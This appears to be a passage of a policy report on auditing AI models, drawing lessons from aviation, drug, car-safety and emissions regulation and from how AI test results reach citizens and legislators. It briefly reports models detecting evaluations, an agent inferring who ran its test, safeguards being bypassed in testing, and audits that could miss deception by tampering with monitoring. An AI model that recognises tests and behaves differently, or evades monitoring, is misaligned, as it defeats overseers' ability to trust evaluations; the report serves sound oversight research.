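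The most serious difference between the Gujarat trial and AI testing is in measurement. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, while AI evaluators have no agreed method of measurement, so honest evaluators can get different scores. The trial also judged auditors on their average accuracy across several pollutants, which reduced the effect of a single unusual reading. An AI evaluator judged on only a few models and tests could look dishonest by chance.

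AI models are easier to back-check than factories because a factory's pollution can change between visits, while a company can keep an exact copy of the model it tested. A back-check for honesty should therefore rerun the company's test several times on that copy, with the same harness and scoring rules. The evaluators should agree beforehand how far the results can differ from the company's before they count its report as false. A company that honestly reported the results of a weak test would still pass, so back-checks can't replace complementary tests or quality reviews.

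Honest variation also weakens deterrence. Suppose a back-check catches 80% of false reports but wrongly flags 30% of honest ones. Honest auditors then risk the penalty too, so lying raises a checked auditor's chance of being penalized by only 50 percentage points. With the same gain and penalty as before, the regulator would have to check more than 20% of reports, instead of 12.5%, to deter lying. Good evaluators might also refuse work in which they could lose their license for an honest result.

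Illinois doesn't license its auditors, so it couldn't penalize them by revoking a license. Illinois, California and the EU also don't provide for routine back-checks. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that an audit may amount to self-audit if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope, and faces few consequences afterward. Illinois does set the scope by law.

The factories also needed a reason to act on honest reports. The dirtiest ones probably cleaned up because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. If an honest report finds that an AI model's safeguards are weak, the developer may well not fix them unless a regulator can restrict the model or customers are likely to stop using it.

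## Aircraft, medicines and cars: how older regulators divide testing

The Gujarat reform changed who chose and paid the auditors, but private firms still did the auditing. In some industries the government does much more of the work itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, the study that the Oxford memo on AI tests builds on, compares nine auditing regimes to identify those industries. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

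The study compares nine regimes by who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Regulators take part in all three tasks for aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and online platforms, and in two for defense contractors. In the other four regimes, they set the standards but leave the rest to others. For radio devices, for example, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

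### Where governments do more of the work

Governments tend to do more when an audit is what Stein and colleagues call "critical". The researchers look at four factors and measure each with a publicly available proxy.

| What makes an audit critical | How the study measures it | Scores higher | Scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood in Britain's National Risk Register | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices |
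| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international standards, and the share still in draft | Aircraft | Company accounts |
| Cost of verifying claims | How invasive the test is, from checking the logic to experiments in real use | Aircraft | Credit ratings |
| Secrecy | The strictest government limits on who may see the information | Nuclear cybersecurity | Medical software |

Governments also do more of the testing where a few firms dominate the market. A regulator can inspect a handful of aircraft makers, but it would struggle to test every radio device on sale.

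Some of the stand-ins are crude. The study uses a British register to rate American risks, and it bases its rating of the harm from medical software on the chance of an accident involving dangerous goods. It rates that harm as high and the harm from online platforms as low, although it lists the same impact and likelihood for both.

A bigger limitation is that the study shows an association but doesn't measure whether any of the regimes work. It assumes that a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the industry. But a government may take over audits in a dangerous industry because voters demanded it after an accident, whether or not its staff do the job better than a private firm would. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and history also shaped these regimes, but nine cases are too few to separate those influences statistically.

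### Applying the rule to two AI checks

The study's findings lead to a three-step rule for choosing an auditor. A government first assesses how critical the audit is, because a critical audit needs either a public body or an auditor the government appoints. It then considers how many audits there will be and who has, or could develop, the staff, skills and access to do them. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that best fits these conditions.

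Testers might examine the inside of an AI model, or build special tools around it, to see whether they can make it help with a weapon. Stein and colleagues would give this job to a public body or to experts it appoints, perhaps working with senior people from the company. The test is critical because the methods aren't standardized and the results could help an attacker. Few enough companies build such models that a government could plausibly handle the volume.

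The rule does, however, let private auditors review a company's procedures. They read documents on how the company identifies risks, who approves decisions and what staff should do in an emergency. Auditors in other industries have long done similar work, and a leak of these documents would be less likely to endanger the public. Illinois will also let private auditors do this, but it lacks the public body that the rule requires to accredit them and penalize poor work.

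The two jobs also differ in size. Eleven specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits replied to the study's request for estimates. If the risks prove serious, a demanding attack on a model could take 10 to 100 people for a month. Reviewing how a company manages quality would take one to three people for two to eight weeks. From these replies and the size of other regulators, the study concludes that a public body in the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff for AI audits.

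The rule's outcome depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. On a scale from 1 to 3, the study's average across all its factors, including market concentration and public attention, is 1.43 for company accounts and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Two governments could therefore follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions if only one of them expects catastrophes.

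### Aircraft: company employees who act for the regulator

In practice, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking of aircraft, even though aviation is one of the study's clearest examples of heavy government involvement. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this works and how it failed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but reviews from outside Congress support many of its findings.

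An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. The FAA can authorize a company to do much of this checking itself, under a system set up in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009. The company appoints some of its own engineers as authorized representatives, who carry out inspections and tests and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a part of the design complies. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the biggest risks, and issues the certificate.

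The FAA was supposed to make good use of its small staff by delegating low-risk, well-understood work and keeping anything new or critical to safety. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

Boeing's 737 MAX was an updated version of a plane first approved in 1967. Boeing added flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from one of two sensors on the outside of the plane. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane for 20 months, as NBC Bay Area reports.

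The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the agency first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff and later delegated them to Boeing too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of the software.

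The FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees to oversee about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. The review team said that may have been too few even for the tasks the FAA kept, and some of the engineers had little experience judging whether a design was safe.

The representatives also had less contact with the FAA than their predecessors, who worked under an older system and dealt directly with someone at the agency. The new system put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's experts. A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, people knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived potential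 "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the plane, unions representing FAA staff had objected to a plan to cut the agency's engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on audits afterward. They warned that the audits would probably miss unsafe features and would come when many planes were already carrying passengers. The audits that the FAA did carry out often found paperwork errors instead of serious hazards.

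Supporters of delegation can point to the safety record of American airlines, which had a single passenger death from 2010 to 2018. This is good evidence that flying was safe, but weaker evidence for the new system, since many of the planes in service had designs that the FAA approved before that system began. The committee thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that process failed. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the rules gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an old design. The OIG also found that Boeing's representatives still weren't independent enough.

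Congress had changed the law by then. An act of December 2020 gives the FAA a say in who can act as a company representative, protects representatives' direct contact with FAA staff, and lets the agency fine companies whose managers interfere. The FAA also can't delegate some checks on critical features until it has examined the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a sudden MCAS failure.

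The FAA also took back some routine work. From late 2019 its own inspectors cleared each new 737 MAX for delivery, a job Boeing had been doing. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began doing this work in alternating weeks. The FAA accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations, but the watchdog lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing designs, which is closely tied to what went wrong.

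A regulator that runs a test itself may still not get an independent result. Before the 737 MAX could fly again, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

Delegation can work when the regulator has enough experts to recognize which tasks it should keep, and when the people acting for it can report bad news without going through their managers. The FAA's Boeing office had too few such experts, and the people acting for it had to report bad news through their managers.

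### Medicines: reading the trial without running it again

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can be sold in the United States, but it rarely runs a trial to check a company's results. A large trial can take years and cost tens of millions of dollars. If the first trial suggests that a drug saves lives, it may also be unethical to give more patients a placebo to confirm the result. The company therefore pays for the trials, and the FDA reviews their quality, which involves much more than reading a report.

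The FDA gets involved before there are any results. A company must submit its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, and the FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. Before the large final trials, the company usually meets FDA staff to discuss which patients to include, what to measure and how big an improvement would matter. The company also sets out its main statistical analysis in advance, so it can't easily pick the one that makes the drug look best.

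The company's application then includes data on individual patients as well as averages. FDA statisticians can redo the calculations, try other reasonable methods, and check whether the result depends on a few patients or one hospital. FDA doctors look closely at deaths, serious side effects and people who dropped out. If a company left out people who quit because the drug made them ill, the drug could look safer than it is.

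But a reviewer can't tell from a data file whether the patients existed, so inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that took part, often choosing those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. They compare the company's data with the original medical records and check that the patients consented and met the conditions for joining, and that the doctors reported the side effects they saw.

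The case of the antibiotic Ketek shows that inspectors can find signs of fraud in a company's trial and their agency can still make poor use of the finding. The trial had more than 24,000 patients. In 2002, FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients and found signs of fraud, for which she later went to prison. The next January, the FDA presented the trial to its outside advisers without telling them about the problems. It later decided not to rely on the trial, but approved Ketek in 2004 using other evidence, including reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. After cases of severe liver damage, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses in 2007.

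This kind of review needs many specialists. The FDA employs doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists to read applications, plus inspectors who know how trials go wrong. Stein and colleagues studied the agency's work on medical devices and found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of its audit teams. They estimate that about 1,200 people there evaluate products and quality. Drug reviewers do different work but need at least as much expertise.

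The FDA gets part of its money from the industry. A company pays more than $4 million to submit a full application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. It can't choose its reviewers or take the application to a more lenient agency, which removes one of the main conflicts of interest in private auditing. Critics still worry that the FDA relies on fees from the companies it regulates, especially as the fees come with target dates for decisions. For a standard application, the target is about ten months after the FDA accepts it for review.

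The FDA's strongest power is that a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. Since 1962 the company has had to provide by law substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that the drug works. The FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is useless or harmful. If the data are incomplete or an inspector finds a problem, it can disregard a clinic's results or ask for another trial. It can also bar a researcher from testing experimental drugs. Doubts about a drug delay its sale, so the company has a strong reason to hand over whatever the reviewers ask for.

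Even a perfect review can't reveal a side effect too rare to show up in the trial. If a drug kills one patient in 20,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will probably include no such deaths. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval and can require the company to do further studies.

The FDA can review a drug without repeating the company's trials because it sees the plan before the results, has access to the original records, and can keep the drug off the market until it is satisfied. If a company could withhold patient data or start selling before the review ended, the same FDA reviewers would find much less.

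### Cars: makers certify their own safety

In the United States, a 1966 law makes carmakers responsible for certifying that their cars meet federal safety standards, such as those for brakes, seat belts and airbags. A new car needs no government approval for crash safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and the test procedures, but each maker decides how to make sure its cars would pass.

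NHTSA checks cars and parts after they go on sale. Every year it buys some new ones on the open market and tests whether they comply with safety standards. Buying them like any other customer makes it harder for a maker to supply a specially prepared car. NHTSA also collects complaints and investigates defects. When it finds a violation or a safety defect, it can order a recall and seek fines.

Carmakers can bring out new models without waiting for a regulator, and NHTSA can spend its limited money on the cars that worry it most. But people are already driving a dangerous car by the time the agency discovers the problem, and some owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. Self-certification works best for faults that a precise standard can describe and a garage can fix before they hurt many people, and it works badly for dangers the standard doesn't cover.

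### Emissions tests that a car could recognize

Pollution rules are stricter about approval. A maker can't sell a car until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that its emissions are within the limits. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes how the maker groups together models with similar engines and emission controls, tests them and sends in the results. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main test imitates city driving and lasts 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. Four other tests cover highway driving, aggressive driving, cold weather, and hot weather with the air conditioning on.

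The EPA then repeats some of the tests at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It picks some vehicles at random and others because they use new technology or have caused problems before. For fuel economy, which it measures partly with the same tests, the EPA has said it confirms about 15% to 20% of makers' results. A maker that sends in false numbers therefore runs a real risk of getting caught.

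Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the repeat tests because they contained software that detected the standard tests and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the software switched off important parts of those controls, and cars with the smaller of two engines emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the rules allow. About 600,000 cars with the software reached American roads over roughly seven years.

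If the EPA had repeated every test, the cars would still have passed every time. In the formula for back-checks, the chance of detecting the lie was close to zero, so even an enormous penalty could not deter it. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that people had expected the threat of American penalties and a ruined reputation to be enough to deter cheating.

Outsiders exposed the cheating by measuring what diesel cars emitted on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to do the testing, and the results, published in 2014, alerted the EPA. The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. By January 2017, the company faced $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties in the Justice Department's case, and prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees.

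The EPA gave three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny part of the car market, Volkswagen hadn't disclosed the software, though the rules required it to, and the EPA had relied entirely on its standard tests when it checked carmakers' results. The second is weak, because a company that is cheating is unlikely to disclose it. The third explains the failure best. Since 1972 the EPA had gone from one standard test to five to reflect real driving better, but carmakers still knew exactly what each test involved.

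There had been warnings. In 1974 the EPA took action against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars. It later brought cases against General Motors, Ford and Honda. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagen's cars before the university study, but nobody noticed until researchers went back to the data. The experts the inspector general interviewed still saw no clear warning sign of fraud. That seems generous to the EPA, given the history, but the experts were right that the software was unusually sophisticated.

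The EPA now adds what it calls special testing. It changes the standard tests, invents new ones, and measures cars' exhaust on the road with portable equipment. Carmakers know that this testing will happen but not what form it will take. The new checks led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of using illegal software in about three model years of diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

The inspector general judged the new controls effective but found no written procedures for them, and worried that the EPA might drop special testing when money was short. The number of staff who check cars had stayed flat since 2012 while applications increased. Special tests also take more thought than standard ones because someone has to keep inventing new ones.

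A standard test is still useful for comparing cars fairly. But if a product can detect the test and change its behavior, repeating the test only confirms that the product can pass it. The EPA's repeat tests became an effective check on cheating once makers could no longer predict all the conditions.

### Crash tests and stars

NHTSA also crashes cars to inform buyers. It began publishing results in the late 1970s and turned them into star ratings, from one to five, in the 1990s. Since 2007, new cars have had to show the stars on the window sticker. A car with few stars can still be legal, because the ratings measure how well it performs beyond the legal minimum. For many years, NHTSA ran its main frontal crash test for the ratings at 35 miles an hour, while the legal standard used 30.

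The ratings are useful only if they help predict how well cars protect people in real accidents. In 1994 NHTSA compared its crash-test results with fatal head-on collisions between two cars. When one car had done well in the tests and the other badly, the driver of the better car was about 20% to 25% less likely to die, after accounting for differences such as the cars' weight and the drivers' ages. This supports the frontal test but provides little evidence about rollovers or side crashes, which need their own tests.

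The effect of stars on what people buy is harder to show. Buyers often say in surveys that safety matters to them, but they also care about price, size and looks, and safer cars tend to be newer and better in other ways. In 1997, a similar program in Europe gave the Rover 100 one star out of four. Sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making the car within about a year. But the design dated from 1980 and was already near the end of its life, so the rating probably just made Rover drop it sooner.

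The evidence that ratings change design is stronger. By the mid-2000s, nearly all the cars that NHTSA tested earned four or five stars for frontal crashes. New legal requirements, including airbags, explain some of the improvement, but makers also designed cars with the ratings in mind and advertised good scores. With nearly all cars scoring so well, the ratings did little to help buyers choose, and NHTSA introduced tougher tests for the 2011 models.

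A private program shows more clearly how carmakers respond to testing. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Many cars did badly at first, and makers strengthened their structures. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in this test and crashed the passenger's side instead. Only one would have earned the same rating. Some makers had strengthened the side that the institute tested and neglected the other. The institute began rating the passenger's side the following year, and makers improved that too.

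Published ratings can therefore push carmakers to exceed legal safety requirements, as long as the tests resemble real crashes, carmakers care about their scores, and testers make the tests harder once almost every car gets top marks.

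## Telling citizens and legislators what the tests found

Crash-test star ratings help car buyers because they bear directly on the one choice buyers face. People who hear about AI tests face several different choices. A citizen has to decide whether to use a chatbot, and how much to trust it with a medical question or a child's homework. A legislator may have to vote on a testing law, set an institute's budget or question a company's executives.

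Published tests of dangerous abilities mostly help the legislator. Finding that a model can break into a weakly defended network matters to whoever runs the network, but it doesn't help someone filling out a tax form judge whether the model's answers will be right. Nearly as many Americans want evaluations for the well-being of children and families (87%) as for national security (88%), according to a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 people reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Lawfare's podcast that companies and academics would love regulators to tell them which evaluations they need. He thought nobody had really discussed which tests would answer the questions that regulators and the public care about.

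### Reports on one model, on many models and on the whole field

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the number of attempts, the computing limit and the ways in which its simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It also recommended steps that organizations can follow without understanding the test, such as installing security updates regularly and keeping full logs.

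Even a careful report like this can mislead. AISI's chart compares several models on the simulated attack, but AISI ran the newest ones ten times each at the full computing limit and some older ones only five times, which a reader comparing the lines could easily miss. The results also went out of date within a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) first says that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities, then explains that AISI had tested a newer version.

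Headlines leave out more detail. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* was accurate, since there were only two simulations and the model had finished each at least once. But the headline omitted that the model failed the second one in 7 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* handled the earlier result better, warning that three successes in ten gave only a partial picture. An institute can make the number of attempts and the lack of defenders harder to leave out by putting them in the same sentence as the result.

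The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of these tests to show how quickly models are changing. This helps a legislator decide whether a law or a budget can wait. The report is less useful to a citizen, who learns that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it tested but not which chatbot to choose. A trend can also look more certain than it is, because it depends on which models and tasks AISI picked.

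The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists building trust and cutting through hype among ministers' aims. These aims can conflict, because if tests show that safeguards are weak, an honest report should make people trust them less.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes research from across the field for governments. Its 2026 edition warned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A legislator can use the report to check whether a witness's claim is mainstream. But it reviews other people's evidence, so it can't settle whether a particular company tested a particular model well.

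According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), the report's advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Readers who see that the panel has representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD might still assume that all of them endorsed the findings. A yearly report on AI is also soon out of date, and the updates between annual editions help with this.

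### Letter grades, assurance levels and briefings

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an index that gives AI companies letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade among the seven companies. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

Anyone can understand a C+, at least roughly, and companies dislike coming last. But the overall grade averages very different things, so a company with weak safeguards could raise its grade by publishing a lot. The grade also applies to the whole company, while a citizen chooses a product. And a C+ could mean "adequate" to one reader and "the least bad" to another. The grades for each area are more useful, especially to a legislator deciding what to ask about.

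Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits rather than companies, using four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They estimated the costs themselves and call those estimates very uncertain.

| Assurance level | Length | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
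| 2, moderate | Months | The auditor repeated the company's tests successfully, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

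Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the technology for the top two levels did not yet exist.

A legislator could learn from the assurance levels whether the auditor had to take the company's word, which the other formats leave vague. A citizen could badly misread the levels, though, by taking "high assurance" to mean "very safe". An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Published reports would also tend to look good, because companies would often fix problems before publication. And an accurate report on one product may be of little use for judging a riskier model that only the company's staff use.

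Legislators can also ask for evidence in person at a hearing, where they can press a witness who avoids a question and the answer goes on the record. At a parliamentary committee in late 2025, for example, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" on AI (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). METR's written testimony to the US Senate gave legislators an outside account of the Hugging Face attack.

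A closed briefing can cover details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how an attack worked. But legislators usually can't repeat what they heard, so outside experts can't correct it. Legislators also see only what the briefer chooses to show. The FDA, for example, presented the Ketek trial to its advisers without mentioning the signs of fraud. A legislator can reduce this risk by asking who disagreed with the conclusion and talking to them separately.

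### Why a good result is not a certificate

A test result describes what a model did under certain conditions. A certificate is a claim that a product meets a standard, and people rely on it without looking at the test. Officials sometimes talk as if AI tests could provide a certificate. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in 2026 that AI models should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

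AISI has never offered that kind of proof. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) describes AISI's tests as early warnings of possible harm and a "supplementary layer of oversight", and says the company decides whether to release a model.

The AI Security Institute says its testers can't be sure they have found everything a model can do, because users may later improve the model with better prompts, more training or new tools. Its automated tests don't reproduce how people really use a model, and it warns against making strong claims based on them alone. It can't test some dangers directly without causing the harm, so it uses substitute tasks and has to show that they are good substitutes. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't rule out danger in another.

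AISI wanted to eventually decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. That would allow a narrow certificate, such as one stating that a model version stayed below a set threshold on a given date. Other industries certify products without proving that nothing can go wrong, so AI tests don't have to be perfect to support a certificate. But evaluators would first have to agree on what to measure and how well the measurement predicts harm, and they don't yet agree on either. The public might also take even a narrowly worded certificate to mean that the model is safe.

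### What the public wants, and how people read labels

In polls, people consistently say they want someone other than the company to test AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. These figures add up to well over 100%, so many people must have wanted more than one tester.

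British answers are more favorable to companies, though the question was different. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 58% said an independent regulator should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely", and the same share named the companies developing the technology. People under 45 leaned toward companies and people over 55 toward regulators. The two surveys don't conflict, because someone can reasonably hold a company responsible for safety without trusting it to check its own work.

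American support for outside review was even higher in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. It asked whether companies should have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", which 89% supported and 11% opposed. It also found that 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

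The question that split 89% to 11% gave people no way to say they were unsure. The survey did offer that option when it asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. In response, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The government had restricted two of Anthropic's models a week earlier, which may have affected the answers. The survey shows broad support for the principle of outside review, but it doesn't show that 89% of Americans have a settled view on how to do it.

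Several other polls come from groups that want stricter rules. One by Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing, as reported in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine the development of advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

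A survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) better shows whether support survives an argument, because people heard the case for and against before they answered. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use. The test would check for legal violations, bias and security flaws, which is much closer to checking a product than to testing whether a model could help build a weapon. The questionnaire also listed things AI programs had already done wrong, such as giving incorrect information, which probably encouraged people to favor a test.

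The public also expects more from testing than evaluators can deliver. Late in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 British adults. Parker reports that 82% backed mandatory safety testing, and 89% wanted proof that AI products are safe before launch, even if that meant delays. AISI's tests can't prove that a product is safe. If a government advertises its testing without explaining this, it encourages people to think that every model on sale has passed.

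Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people trust it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults, found that 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust stayed low. People may overrate their own knowledge, however.

Research on other product labels gives some idea of how people would read an AI safety label. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018), the economist Sébastien Houde studied how refrigerator buyers used Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. Some relied heavily on the label and paid little attention to electricity costs, while others did the opposite or ignored both. Similarly, some people could rely on a "tested by the government" label on a chatbot instead of reading the detailed test results, while others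 could ignore the label.

Evaluators sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 participants. People who saw a numerical range trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, if at all. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found a related problem in climate reports that officially defined "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Many readers took it to mean much less, and printing the numbers next to the words helped. None of these studies used AI tests, but they suggest that "3 of 10 attempts" is better than "30%", which doesn't show how few attempts there were, or "sometimes succeeded".

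### One attack test and one review, in plain words

For a citizen, AISI's April result could read:

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network, and it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to say how often it would succeed, and since nobody was defending the network, the test doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-protected company.

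A legislator needs more about the strength of the evidence and what has changed since:

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can carry out the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might do better. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the attack would succeed against a well-defended company. The test also provided little information about attacks on industrial equipment. A newer version has since succeeded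 in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic should be asked which version its customers are using.

The range of 7% to 65% is a standard 95% interval for three successes in ten attempts, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. It accounts only for chance variation in the results. A real network could be much harder to attack than the simulated one, and more simulated runs would not show how much harder.

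A quality review is harder to summarize because the reviewer may accept a company's conclusion and still find its evidence poor. METR did this with Anthropic's claim about automated research. For a citizen:

METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic for its reviews, found that a staff survey was too weak to support the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR still thinks the risk is very low, based on its own tests and months of public use, but it didn't check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

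And for a legislator:

METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic for its reviews, examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, but the lowest answer they could give covered any chance below 50%, so the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR still agrees that the risk is very low, because its own tests and months of public use showed no sign that the model could automate dangerous research. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up talks with five of the employees, did not review the danger from chemical or biological weapons, and needed the company's permission to publish. Anthropic should say whether it will use a better survey, or some other evidence, before it makes the same claim about a more capable model.

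A summary that leaves out either METR's agreement or its criticism would mislead a legislator about what to do next. The company needs better evidence for its next model, but it may not need to withdraw this one.

### What should stay secret

Some details plainly help attackers, including working attack code, unfixed flaws, and the exact prompts that got past a safeguard. Planning a realistic test also often requires very sensitive information about attack methods and the people who might use them.

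AISI also keeps its test methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to Buckley. The risk of manipulation is a reason to hide an exact danger threshold as well as the questions, because a company that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it.

Supporters of secrecy also point out that harmless details can be revealing in combination. AISI saw this happen when an agent in one of its test environments worked out who was running the test. Likewise, an attacker might use a list of the exact attacks a model failed to carry out to learn where the model needs human help.

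But none of this justifies withholding everything. An institute could almost always publish as much as AISI did about Mythos Preview. It could also disclose whether the safeguards were on and whether the company fixed what the testers found. The US center went much further when it halted publication, withholding conclusions as well as dangerous details. Verasight asked about disclosing results, so the 89% support it found is compatible with keeping the test questions secret.

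When evaluators have to cut something from a report, Brundage and colleagues would still give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. That statement could matter a great deal, as METR's criticism of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report suggests. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

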